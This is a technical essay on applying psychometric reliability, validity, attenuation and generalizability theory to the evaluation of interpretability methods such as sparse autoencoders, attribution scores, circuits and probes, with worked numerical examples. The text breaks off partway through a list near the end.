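# Reliability and validity in the evaluation of interpretability methods

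## Reliability, validity and the methods to be judged

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out what a neural network computes internally and why it produces its outputs. Its methods produce explanations, such as a list of the words that mattered most to an answer, or a small part of the network that carries out a task. Interpretability researchers need to tell whether an instrument measures anything when nobody can observe the quantity directly. Psychometricians, who study the theory of mental tests, have worked on the same problem for more than a century. They divide it into reliability and validity. Reliability is the share of the variation in a set of scores that comes from real differences between the things scored rather than from the conditions of measurement. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of what it is supposed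 to measure.

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) shows that the problem arises in practice. Paulo and Belrose trained two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the same layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. An SAE is a network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a sum of a few entries from a learned dictionary. Researchers call each entry a feature and hope that it corresponds to a concept. Both SAEs had about 32,000 features and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens of text in the same order. They differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights. Because features come in no particular order, the two sets were paired by an algorithm that maximises the average similarity of the pairs, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. A feature counted as shared if it got the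 same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By this measure, 42% of the features were shared. For a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

A researcher who discarded every feature that the other seed missed would lose some that were easy to interpret. One of these responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 on a test of explanation quality. A feature can also be real and still be missing from a given run. In small synthetic dictionaries where the true features are known, *When can an interpretability claim be trusted* (2026) reports that 55% of them were recovered by only one or two of the three seeds. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that unstable features had little individual effect on the model's predictions, yet reflected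 low-dimensional subspaces that recurred across seeds and that each SAE divided differently. Two runs can therefore disagree about the features but agree about the subspaces. How much this disagreement matters depends on what the researcher wanted to claim.

### Four kinds of method

An attribution method gives each input or internal component a number for how much it contributed to an output. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) sort these methods into three families in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*. The first perturbs the input, for example by covering patches of an image with grey squares, and records how far the prediction moves. The second uses gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in each pixel or word, and needs less computation than the first. The third fits a simple linear model to the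 network's behaviour around one input and uses the model's coefficients as the scores.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that supposedly produces a behaviour. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, defines it as a set of nodes and edges in the model's computation graph, where a node is typically an attention head or a feedforward layer. In the best-known example, the model is given a text in which Mary and John went to a store and John gave an apple to someone, and it should continue with "Mary". To find the circuit, researchers commonly replace the activation of one component with the value it takes on an altered sentence and record how much the output changes. They do this (or a fast approximation of it) for every component or connection, average over many sentences, and keep the ones with large effects. So a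 circuit often begins as an attribution, which is turned into a set by a cutoff that can separate two edges with almost equal effects.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read some property from a model's activations. In the studies reviewed in *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), the property is usually linguistic, such as a word's part of speech. The researcher gets an accuracy score and, if the classifier is linear, a direction in activation space defined by its weights. High accuracy shows that the information can be extracted from the activations, but not that the model uses it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still urge care about what to infer from the mere presence of information in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

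Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder without naming a property in advance. An encoder turns each activation vector into a much longer one with few non-zero entries, a decoder reconstructs the original vector from it, and training reduces the reconstruction error. The output is a dictionary of directions, often tens of thousands, together with the inputs that activate each one. People or another language model then label the directions.

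### Classical test theory

The oldest theory of reliability starts from one equation. An observed score X is the sum of a true score T and an error E:

X = T + E

The true score, T, is the average score that a person or object would get over endless repetitions of the same procedure. Revelle and Condon (2019), in *Reliability from α to ω*, warn against confusing it with Platonic truth. If a bathroom scale always adds two kilos, its true scores are two kilos too high, but its readings contain no error, because error here means deviation from T.

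Because errors average out to zero and are uncorrelated with T, the variances add up, and reliability is the part that belongs to T:

reliability = var(T) / var(X) = 1 − var(E) / var(X)

If a researcher scores a batch of SAE features for interpretability, and the true scores have a variance of 0.03 and the errors a variance of 0.01, reliability is 0.75. The typical error in a single score is the standard deviation of the observed scores times the square root of (1 − reliability), here 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. If a feature scored 0.2 above the average, the best guess is that its true score is only 0.15 above it, so anyone who picks the highest-scoring features should expect them to score a little lower next time. In a more uniform batch, with a true variance of 0.01 and the same error variance, reliability falls to 0.5. Reliability depends on both the scoring procedure and the population of features,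 so a coefficient estimated on one set of features can't be assumed to hold for another.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, apply much the same reasoning to circuits. They treat the effect of replacing one component on one sentence as a random draw, and define the component's importance as the expected effect over the distribution of sentences and alterations. This expected effect corresponds to a true score. Any dataset yields only an estimate of it, and small fluctuations in the estimates can produce large differences in the structure of the resulting circuit.

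T can't be observed, so reliability has to be estimated indirectly, by repeating the measurement. If two measurements have the same true scores and uncorrelated errors of equal variance, their covariance is var(T) and their correlation is the reliability. The standard estimates differ in what serves as the repeat measurement.

| Estimate | In mental testing | Counterpart in interpretability |
|---|---|---|
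| Test-retest | The same people take the same test later | The same method, model and data with a new random seed |
| Alternate forms | The same people answer new questions of the same kind | A new batch of prompts, or the old prompts in other words |
| Split halves | Two halves of one test, scored separately | Component scores from two halves of one prompt set |
| Internal consistency | Agreement among all the questions of one test | Agreement among prompts about which components matter |
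| Agreement between raters | Several judges rate the same people | Several language models or people rate the same explanations |

The counterparts match less closely than a table suggests. Unlike a person, a frozen model does not forget, learn or change mood between two sittings. Computing a plain gradient on a fixed input also involves no randomness, so running it twice gives identical numbers and an uninformative retest correlation of 1. A retest is informative only if it varies something that could have been different, such as the seed, which Paulo and Belrose varied.

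A correlation requires scores for the same objects on each occasion, but two separately trained dictionaries have no common list of objects until someone matches their features. Researchers therefore tend to report overlap for sets and dictionaries, often as the Jaccard index, which is the number of elements in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Overlap measures stability, meaning how little an explanation changes when a condition that should not matter changes. It is not a ratio of variances, so having 42% of features in common does not mean a reliability of 0.42.

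A split-half correlation needs correcting, because half a test is noisier than a whole one. If the halves correlate at r, the Spearman-Brown formula estimates the reliability of the full test as 2r / (1 + r), so a correlation of 0.6 becomes a reliability of 0.75. The result also depends on how the test is split. Revelle and Condon split a 24-item extraversion questionnaire in over a million ways and got reliabilities from 0.42 to 0.81. A spread this wide suggests that the questions don't all measure one thing, and they connect it with an older criticism that this questionnaire mixes sociability with impulsivity, which are barely related. A prompt set can be mixed in the same way. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that prompts with different templates tend to activate different circuits in the model. Where that happens, low agreement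 between two wordings of a task partly reflects real differences between the circuits, and it would be wrong to treat all of it as measurement error.

The usual measure of internal consistency is Cronbach's alpha. For n questions, it is n / (n − 1) times one minus the ratio of the summed question variances to the variance of the total score, and it rises as the questions correlate more strongly. It is easy to compute from a single sitting, which is probably why people overuse it. In Revelle and Condon's mood data, alpha was between 0.83 and 0.87, but scores two days apart correlated at only 0.36 to 0.39. Similarly, strong agreement between component scores across prompts does not show what would happen if a researcher altered those prompts in another way.

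The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the common measure of reliability for raters who give numbers. It is the variance between objects divided by the sum of that variance and the variance within each object across raters. Kappa coefficients are used for raters who sort things into categories. In *Test “reliability”* (1947), Cronbach distinguished four definitions of reliability and noted that their coefficients are not interchangeable. Generalizability theory, a later extension, estimates several sources of error in one design.

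### From a criterion to an interpretation

Repeated weighing will not reveal that a bathroom scale is two kilos off. Finding the error requires evidence from outside the scale. Early testers looked for such evidence in a criterion. For example, they considered a test of clerical aptitude valid to the extent that its scores correlated with later performance in clerical work. This works well as long as everyone accepts the criterion.

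Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, addressed cases where no such criterion exists. They wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." In their example, a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That coefficient is enough to show how well the test predicts sweating. A claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, since the test might measure academic ambition instead. The test would have to correlate positively with other signs of anxiety, such as ratings of tenseness by people who know the student, and negligibly with social class or vocational aims.

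They also held that high stability can count for or against an interpretation, depending on the theory. For example, a measure of passing moods is suspect if its scores never change. If Wu and colleagues are right about templates, a circuit method that returns the same circuit for every wording of a task is also suspect.

Later writers widened the idea. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, treats validity as a property of the meaning of the scores, not of the test. He describes two main threats: a test may cover too little of what it is meant to measure, or its scores may pick up something irrelevant, as when a history exam written in difficult prose partly measures reading. This contamination is reliable variance, so it recurs at every retest. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, made the procedure more explicit. The evaluator writes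 down each inference and assumption that leads from the responses to the conclusion, then judges whether they are plausible.

The joint standards of three American professional bodies, which Shepard (2016) quotes and defends, define validity as the support that evidence and theory give to interpretations of scores "for proposed uses of tests". Cizek (2016), in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that this definition combines two incompatible concerns, what a score means and whether anyone should act on it. An example from interpretability gives his objection some support. A probe's accuracy may be a good measure of how much information one can extract from a layer, but poor grounds for using the probe as a safety monitor.

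### Faithfulness, and three things that can be unreliable

Scores for explanations of models are usually interpreted as measuring faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation is correct about what the model computes, for a stated claim. The claim must be stated because different tests go by the name of faithfulness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares several of them. Sufficiency keeps only the words that the explanation marks as important and checks that the model's confidence hardly drops. Comprehensiveness deletes those words and checks that confidence drops a lot. If a film review contains two glowing adjectives, either of which would settle the model's verdict alone, an explanation that names only one of them does very well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues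 prove that such criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, and they note that a reliable metric may still specify the wrong requirement.

For circuits, Mueller and colleagues use a ratio:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

Here m measures how strongly the model's output favors the right answer, and "empty" is the model with every component knocked out. If m is 3 for the full model, 0 for the empty one and 2.4 for the circuit, faithfulness is 0.8. That number is an evaluation score, which a metric assigns to an explanation, in this case the circuit. Researchers use many such scores to rank methods. *MIB* computes faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and compares methods by areas derived from the resulting curve. It has a public leaderboard for this, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared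 Task* (2025) describes a competition on the same benchmark.

Explanations, scores and rankings can each be reliable without the others being so. Two circuits can share few edges and still both reproduce the model's answers, so Méloux and colleagues measure the overlap between circuits separately from how often a circuit's output differs from the model's. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) examined a common pipeline in which one language model describes an SAE feature in words and another uses the description to predict where the feature is active. Changing parts of the pipeline left the descriptions similar but changed the scores a great deal. With a fresh random draw of example texts, the ICC of one widely used score on Pythia-160M was about zero, and the ten best features on one draw did not reliably overlap with the ten best on another. Mean scores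 were steady in most conditions, so reporting only the mean would have hidden these problems.

How much noise in the scores matters depends on the decision. Random errors largely cancel in an average over thousands of features, so someone choosing between two SAE designs may be able to use scores that are too noisy to trust for any single feature, if the designs differ enough. Someone who wants to pick ten features and steer a model with them needs scores that are reliable for each feature, because the errors aren't averaged out.

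## When unreliability limits validity

Random error in a score also weakens its correlation with everything else. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman gave a formula for how much. Traub's *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective* recounts the dispute this started with the statistician Karl Pearson, who had found that brothers' traits correlated at about 0.5, whether the traits were physical or mental. Spearman objected that random error had lowered the figure for mental traits, and put the corrected value at 0.8. Pearson replied that the formula was "clearly wrong", since it could produce correlations above 1, and told Spearman to publish a proof, which he did in 1907. Lord and Novick gave classical test theory its systematic form in 1968.

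### The attenuation formula

Suppose a researcher has two numbers for each attention head in a model. X is an attribution score, and Y is the change in the model's output when the researcher knocks that head out. Both contain error:

X = T_X + E_X

Y = T_Y + E_Y

If the errors are uncorrelated with the true scores and with each other, the covariance of X and Y equals the covariance of T_X and T_Y. The errors add nothing to it, but they do add to the variances of X and Y. A correlation is a covariance divided by the product of two standard deviations, so the errors leave the numerator alone and enlarge the denominator. The standard deviation of T_X is √(reliability of X) times that of X, and the same goes for Y. Substituting these gives the attenuation formula:

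observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

Suppose the true correlation, between T_X and T_Y, is 0.8, and the reliabilities are 0.40 and 0.70. The researcher should expect to observe a correlation of about 0.8 × √(0.40 × 0.70) = 0.42, and may wrongly conclude that the attributions have little to do with what the heads do.

The observed correlation between X and a criterion is highest when the true correlation is 1 and the criterion contains no error, and it then equals √(reliability of X). A reliability of 0.40 therefore caps the correlation with any criterion at 0.63. This limit is less strict than the common saying that a measure must be reliable before it can be valid. A score with a reliability of only 0.25 can still correlate at 0.5 with a criterion, which researchers in many fields would consider respectable.

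Scoring more heads doesn't help. It makes the estimate of the correlation more precise, but as *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* points out, the gap between the observed and the true correlation remains. What does help is scoring each head more often. Averaging k runs with independent errors divides the error variance by k, and the general Spearman-Brown formula gives the new reliability, where r is the reliability of one run:

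reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For six runs with r = 0.40, this is 2.4 / 3 = 0.80. The table shows how the correlation changes if the criterion's reliability stays at 0.70.

| Attribution runs averaged | Reliability of the attribution | Expected correlation with the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 12 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Endless | 1.00 | 0.67 |

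After six attribution runs, noise in the criterion lowers the correlation more than noise in the attribution scores does. Averaging two knockout measurements per head would raise the correlation to 0.65, a larger gain than another six attribution runs would give. These estimates assume that errors are independent across runs. Running six seeds on one set of prompts averages out the error due to seeds but not the error due to prompts.

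The effect also appears in real data. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* took pairs of psychological measures with plenty of data and drew smaller samples from them 1,000 times at each of several reliability levels. The average correlation fell below its full-data value as reliability dropped.

### Running the formula backwards

Dividing an observed correlation by √(reliability of X × reliability of Y) gives an estimate of the true correlation. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses split-half reliabilities to correct the correlation between an information measure and a judge model's accuracy in this way. The correction can be large. In *The reliability paradox*, Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) used it on the correlation between two tests of how well people hold back a response, which rose from 0.52 to 0.90.

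A corrected correlation can also be badly off. Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023), in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, simulated realistic studies with a true correlation of 0.80, and the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72. Spearman had answered Pearson's complaint by attributing values above 1 to sampling error and recommending that researchers set them to 1. Doing so hides the instability without removing it, since values below 1 are affected too. Schumacker, in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, relays several cautions, including that corrected correlations are unsuited to hypothesis tests and that correction is no substitute for precise measurement.

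If two forms of a test measure slightly different things, their correlation underestimates the test's reliability, and the correction for attenuation is then too large, as Johnson argues in *Test Reliability and Correction for Attenuation*. Estimating an interpretability method's reliability from two prompt templates that activate different circuits would therefore make the method look more valid than it is after correction.

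### Single explanations, sets and directions

The formula applies to correlations across many objects. One such correlation is a metric that Barez and colleagues call intervention-effect agreement. It is computed over inputs that elicit some behaviour, and it correlates the attribution to a set of components with the effect of intervening on them. Unreliable attributions limit how high this correlation can be. Barez and colleagues also list an effect-size error, the average gap between the attribution and the effect, which can detect errors that a correlation misses. If every attribution is twice the real effect, the correlation is perfect even though the attributions are wrong by a factor of two.

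The ceiling that reliability places on validity does not apply to a claim about a single object, such as the claim that one particular head copies names in one particular model. A reliability coefficient requires variance between objects, and here there is only one. A standard error can still describe how much the evidence would change on repetition. The claim may be true even if the method that suggested it ranks the other heads almost at random.

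The formula also needs one number per object, but many explanations are sets or directions. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, provide evidence that the overlap between two circuits doesn't cap their faithfulness in the same way. They wrote variants of four tasks, for example by changing the syntax or the number of people in a sentence, and found a circuit for each variant on 600 prompts. Then they took pairs of variants and checked whether each circuit reproduced the model's behaviour on 200 held-out prompts of the other variant nearly as well as that variant's own circuit did.

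| Outcome | Pairs (of 136) | Median Jaccard overlap of edges |
|---|---|---|
| Both circuits transfer | 43 | 0.54 |
| Only one transfers | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither transfers | 7 | 0.45 |

Overlap was lower in the seven complete failures, but it did not distinguish pairs that transferred in both directions from pairs that transferred in only one. There is no formula for calculating an upper limit on faithfulness from a Jaccard index.

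A researcher who wants to use the attenuation formula can apply it to the scores each edge had before the cutoff, or to how often each edge appears in the circuit over repeated runs. For two probe directions, the researcher can project the same inputs onto both and correlate the results. The reliability of these edge scores or projections limits their own validity, but it does not set a ceiling on how faithful the whole circuit is.

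### Shared errors

In his first proof, Spearman paid little attention to the requirement that the errors in X and Y be independent. Later proofs stressed it, and William Brown, who derived the Spearman-Brown formula at the same time as Spearman, doubted that real errors met it. Spearman conceded that a person who is ill on the day of both tests will do badly on both, but answered that the investigator should then design a better experiment.

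In interpretability, an odd batch of prompts has the same effect as an illness. If a researcher computes the attributions and the knockout effects on the same hundred prompts, and a few of those prompts happen to rely heavily on one head, both numbers for that head go up together. The formula then gains a second term:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y) + error correlation × √((1 − reliability of X) × (1 − reliability of Y))

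With the same reliabilities as before and an error correlation of 0.5, the second term is 0.21, so the researcher observes a correlation of 0.64 instead of 0.42. If the true correlation were zero, the observed correlation would still be 0.21. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* makes the general point that independent errors always weaken a correlation, while correlated errors can also inflate it.

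Using separate prompts for discovery and evaluation solves part of the problem. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) describes a study that ran four circuit-discovery methods with 30 seeds per task and 100 prompts per seed, and used separate prompts for evaluation. The four methods shared their discovery prompts, which makes the comparison between them fair but could inflate the correlation between any two methods' scores. A simple check is to split the prompts into two batches and compute both X and Y on each. If X from one batch correlates more strongly with Y from the same batch than with Y from the other, the errors are shared.

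Using the same prompts for both measurements is a problem only when the claim is about the task in general, because the peculiarities of those prompts then count as error. If the aim is only to explain the model's behaviour on those hundred prompts, both measurements should use them, because their peculiarities are part of what needs explaining.

### How much the objects differ

Reliability falls when the objects being measured are more alike, and the ceiling on validity falls with it. Suppose the error in a feature's score has a standard deviation of 0.05. If the features' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, reliability is 0.0100 / 0.0125 = 0.80, and the ceiling on any correlation is 0.89. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 0.02, reliability is 0.0004 / 0.0029 = 0.14, and the ceiling is 0.37.

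Hedge and colleagues found that well-established psychological tasks can produce strong effects that are unreliable measures of individual differences. They tested students twice, three weeks apart. In the flanker task, people indicate which way an arrow points while the arrows around it point the same way or the opposite way. Conflicting arrows slow people down, and this effect replicates easily. In the first study, the response times in the two conditions had ICCs of 0.74 and 0.66, but the difference between them had an ICC of only 0.40. The difference had a typical error of 15 milliseconds, smaller than that of either response time. But people who are slow in one condition tend to be slow in both, so the subtraction had also removed most of the variation between people. Another effect, the tendency to react faster to a large letter than to the small letters that make it up, was strong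 in every session but had an ICC of zero.

Experimenters like effects that are about the same in everyone because they are easy to detect in an average, but this uniformity makes them poor measures of differences between people. Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, explains that the power of a test on a mean depends on the sum of the true variance and the error variance, while reliability depends on their ratio, so you can't infer one from the other. Hedge and colleagues stress that their results don't make the tasks invalid. The problem can also sometimes be fixed. Kucina, Wells and colleagues (2023), in *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks*, redesigned several such tasks and measured differences between people reliably in under 100 trials per task.

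The steady averages and near-zero ICCs that van der Ben and colleagues found for feature scores show the same pattern. A researcher can easily produce it by accident by discarding every feature that looks uninterpretable before estimating reliability on the rest, which narrows the spread and lowers the coefficient. The opposite mistake makes a method look better than it is. If 20 heads in a model matter a great deal and several hundred do nothing, an attribution score that only separates the two groups will have high reliability over all heads, even if it orders the 20 at random. Anyone who cares about the order of those 20 needs the reliability among them, ideally reported with the size of the error in the score's own units.

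### A reliable score can be wrong

A true score is defined in terms of endlessly repeated measurements, but so much repetition would change any person. Borsboom, in *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, discusses the thought experiment behind the definition, in which someone brainwashes the test-taker after every sitting. A frozen model doesn't change between measurements, so it needs no brainwashing. But repeating a measurement on it will not expose a constant bias, which is part of the true score, just as the true score of a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high includes the extra two kilos.

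Some biases shift all the scores by about the same amount, which leaves their correlations intact. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found a possible example on Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAE features. In one test there, a language model is given a description of a feature and judges whether the marked words in a text fit it. Texts in which the feature was inactive had an average of 3.6 marks, compared with 1.9 for texts in which it was active. A rule given the number of marks on the inactive texts, but not the description, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models. Chen points out that varying the settings of such a pipeline can't reveal a cue that is present in every setting. A preregistered test using another scorer and a related cue did not show that the cue changed the order of the features, so the level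 of these scores is more doubtful than the rankings.

Other biases differ from object to object, and these can raise reliability. Suppose that 50% of the variance in a score comes from the property of interest, 40% from a stable but irrelevant property and 10% from random error, all uncorrelated. Reliability is 0.90, so validity could be as high as 0.95, but the score's correlation with the property of interest is only √0.50 = 0.71. Removing the irrelevant part lowers reliability to 50/60 = 0.83 but raises the correlation to 0.91, so a researcher who compared the two scores on reliability alone would choose the less valid one.

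In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) trained image networks to predict how authentic people find AI-generated pictures. The average human ratings had a reliability of 0.67, so no prediction could correlate with them at more than about 0.82. For a single trained copy of a network, the ceiling was the square root of the ratings' reliability multiplied by the reliability of the network's predictions, which came to between 0.74 and 0.78. Ten retrained copies of one network, ResNet152, agreed with each other at 0.91 but correlated with the human ratings at only 0.51. This network, which Re Depaolini and Hasson call "consistently inaccurate", also had the largest prediction error of the six tested. Two others predicted authenticity fairly well, but mostly by tracking image quality, which correlates with authenticity at 0.84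 in the human ratings.

The design of an intervention can also introduce a stable bias. Han and Kim (2026), in *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, studied models that estimate from an ultrasound clip how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat. To test whether a model used the left ventricle, they replaced that region with other pixels from the same image and compared the effect on the prediction with that of replacing a control region of equal size. Two independent batches of replacements gave reliabilities of 0.90 to 0.98. Replacing the ventricle throughout the clip changed one model's prediction twice as much as replacing the control region. Replacing it only in the two frames that an expert had annotated changed the prediction 0.95 times as much as the control, as though the model ignored the ventricle. But the ventricle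 was still visible in the other 30 frames, a flaw that repeating the test would not have revealed.

Circuit evaluations are also sensitive to how activations are replaced. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, the circuit with the better faithfulness score sometimes did worse on held-out prompts. In one pool of circuits, this happened in 24.4% of comparisons when the evaluation replaced activations with resampled ones, and in 46.2% when it used mean activations.

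### The dispute among psychometricians

Psychometricians disagree about how closely validity depends on reliability. In "Can There Be Validity Without Reliability?" (1994), the education researcher Pamela Moss answered yes. Reliability coefficients require several independent readings of standardised work, which she argued discourages richer assessments such as portfolios. She proposed that readers who know the student and the context discuss the whole body of work, and treat disagreement as a reason to look further rather than as error. In *Validity and reliability in educational assessment and testing*, Matters, Pitman and O'Brien (1998) took up her idea and argued that there is room for both approaches, with more weight on contextual judgement than in the past.

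Mislevy (1994), in *Can There Be Reliability Without "Reliability"?*, replied that whether validity requires reliability depends on what "reliability" means. Validity doesn't require particular coefficients, such as the correlation between raters, but it does require evidence credible enough for the intended conclusion. This seems right for interpretability. A detailed study of one circuit resembles a portfolio, with knockouts, attention patterns and altered prompts that all bear on a single claim. It has no reliability coefficient and doesn't need one, but it does need some reason, beyond one team's persuasive story, to think that another competent team would reach the same conclusion.

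*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) made a more radical break. It defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's outcomes. Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh had separated the question of what validity means from the question of how anyone can know that a test has it. Correlations belong to the second question. On the causal definition, a very noisy thermometer is a valid measure of temperature because temperature moves the reading, although attenuation limits how much a single reading reveals.

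The causal definition of validity suits interpretability research because researchers can change a mechanism inside a model and see whether the score responds, which is rarely possible with a person's intelligence. But a score that responds weakly to its target and mostly to noise still meets the definition, even though it is useless for picking out individual features. The definition also requires the attribute to exist, and it isn't obvious that a feature's "interpretability" is a single property that could cause anything.

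Jane Loevinger raised a different problem in 1954, the attenuation paradox, in which making a test more reliable can make it less valid. Harold Gulliksen had noticed this in 1945, according to *Reactions to the Attenuation Paradox*, and Tucker, in *Maximum Validity of a Test with Equivalent Items*, worked out the mathematics for tests made up of equivalent questions. For example, a test might have ten pass-or-fail questions, each of which half of the people pass, with ability normally distributed. If the underlying correlation between ability and each question is 0.8, the test has a reliability of 0.89 and correlates with ability at 0.90. If the underlying correlation is 1, everyone above the median in ability passes all ten questions and everyone below it fails them all. Reliability rises to 1, but the correlation with ability drops to 0.80 because the test now sorts people into only two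 groups.

This is consistent with the attenuation formula, since 0.80 is still below the ceiling of 1, but it shows that raising the ceiling on validity doesn't have to raise validity itself. Lord (1954), in *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"*, replied that the ordinary correlation is the wrong measure here because the relation between ability and score is curved. A coefficient suited to curved relations reduces the paradox but doesn't eliminate it. Lord also thought that people greatly exaggerated how often it occurs in real tests.

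Interpretability may be more exposed to this problem than school exams are. The cutoff that turns edge scores into a circuit discards information in the same way. Researchers can also raise reliability by making their prompts more alike. One task in the study by Rai and colleagues was to recall which object was in which box. A circuit found on prompts about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on prompts of that kind, and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth. Results from prompts that all ask about the first object would probably agree well with each other, but would give a misleading picture of how the model does the task.

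### The form that carries over

If an interpretability method gives numerical scores to many comparable objects, and its errors are independent of the errors in the criterion, its correlation with that criterion can't exceed the square root of its reliability. That reliability must be estimated for the same objects and for the conditions the claim is meant to cover. This limit does not guarantee any minimum validity, and it does not apply to a single explanation, which can be faithful even when a second run returns a different one.

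The ceiling also helps researchers spot problems. With reliabilities of 0.40 and 0.70, a correlation should exceed 0.53 only by chance, so the 0.64 from shared prompts should concern the researcher. The sample may be too small, the reliability estimate may be too low because it came from prompts that involve different circuits, or the method and the criterion may share errors. Recomputing the criterion on fresh prompts is an easy way to test for shared errors.

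## Designing a study that separates seed, prompt and method variance

Classical test theory puts every source of error into one term, E. That is enough to calculate reliability, but not to decide whether to add seeds, prompts or methods. Generalizability theory splits E into named sources. Lee Cronbach and two colleagues published the first article on it in 1963, and Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam set it out in full in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972). The National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991) explains that retests, alternate forms and internal consistency each pick up a different kind of error, and that generalizability theory estimates all of them at once.

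*Generalizability Theory* (Shavelson and Webb, 1981) describes a case where separating the sources of variance matters. Two interviewers each talked to the same 20 survivors of a disaster, and two raters scored the interviews for anxiety. The variance was 1.84 for differences between survivors, 0.27 for the raters' disagreement about how to order them, and 1.82 for the interviewers' disagreement. A score from one interviewer and one rater therefore had a reliability of 0.33, and with a single interviewer, no number of raters could have raised it above 0.50. In interpretability, an attribution method plays a similar role to the interviewer because it draws the information out of the model.

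### The claim, the object and the facets

The design starts with a stated claim, for example that certain attention heads matter most when a particular model determines that John gave the apple to Mary. The object of measurement is what the claim compares, here the heads of one frozen model. The facets are the measurement conditions that could have been different, such as the seed, the prompts and the attribution method. A head's universe score is its average score over all the conditions the claim covers, and it replaces the true score of classical test theory.

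In the teaching module *Generalizability Theory*, Brennan (1992) stresses that the investigator decides which conditions are admissible. One investigator might accept only college instructors as essay raters, while another might accept only high school teachers. Likewise, an attention head has no universe score until the investigator specifies which prompts and methods are admissible.

Choosing which prompt wordings to compare takes some judgement. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial on using language models to grade text, points out that a rewording that adds a grading criterion is a different instrument rather than another version of the same prompt. Including such rewordings makes the error look too large, while using only near-identical ones makes it look too small. Kishore advises varying only features that should not matter, such as the order of the instructions,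 and having two experts confirm that the wordings are equivalent before collecting data.

The object of measurement can change with the claim. Shavelson and Webb describe a principle of symmetry, due to Jean Cardinet and colleagues, by which any facet can become the object of measurement. If the claim is that one attribution method is better than another, as on the *MIB* leaderboard, the methods are the objects, and the models and tasks are facets. The same table of scores might be used to rank both heads and methods. But a study that ranks heads very reliably may be useless for ranking methods, particularly if it has 144 heads and only three methods.

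### Three kinds of seed

A sentence such as "we used five seeds" can describe three different experiments.

- The **model-training seed** sets the starting weights of the model under study. A new one produces a new model, so two results may differ because the models really differ and the method described both correctly.
- The **method seed** controls randomness inside the interpretability method, such as the starting weights of an SAE or a probe. The model stays the same.
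- The **evaluation seed** controls how an explanation gets its score, for example which texts a scorer sees. The model and the explanation both stay the same. The ICC of about zero that van der Ben and colleagues found came from a change of this kind.

Averaging over evaluation seeds gives a more precise score for one explanation, but it doesn't make the explanation more stable. The three seeds should be separate settings, because if a script passes the same number to every random generator, changing that number changes them all at once, and no analysis can separate the effects afterwards.

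Method seeds are easy to study when the objects are heads of a frozen model, because each head keeps its identity from run to run and the researcher only has to run the method again. Features from a retrained SAE have no such identity, so Paulo and Belrose had to match them across runs.

Retrained models have the same problem. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, notes that a head's position within its layer is arbitrary in a standard transformer. The third head of layer 5 in one model therefore need not correspond to the third head of layer 5 in another, even if both have the same architecture and training data. If a researcher matches heads by number across training seeds, differences between heads in the same layer will show up as disagreement between seeds, and the reliability may come out low even if every model contains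 the same heads in a different order.

To cross heads with training seeds, the researcher must first match heads across seeds by what they do. If the researcher pairs the heads with the most similar scores and then reports how well the paired scores agree, the agreement is partly an artefact of the matching. It is safer to match on one set of prompts and compare scores on another.

### Which models a finding should cover

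Sometimes matching is unnecessary because the claim is about something that every model has. Trott lists five respects in which a finding might carry over from one model to another:

- function: some head in each model does the same job;
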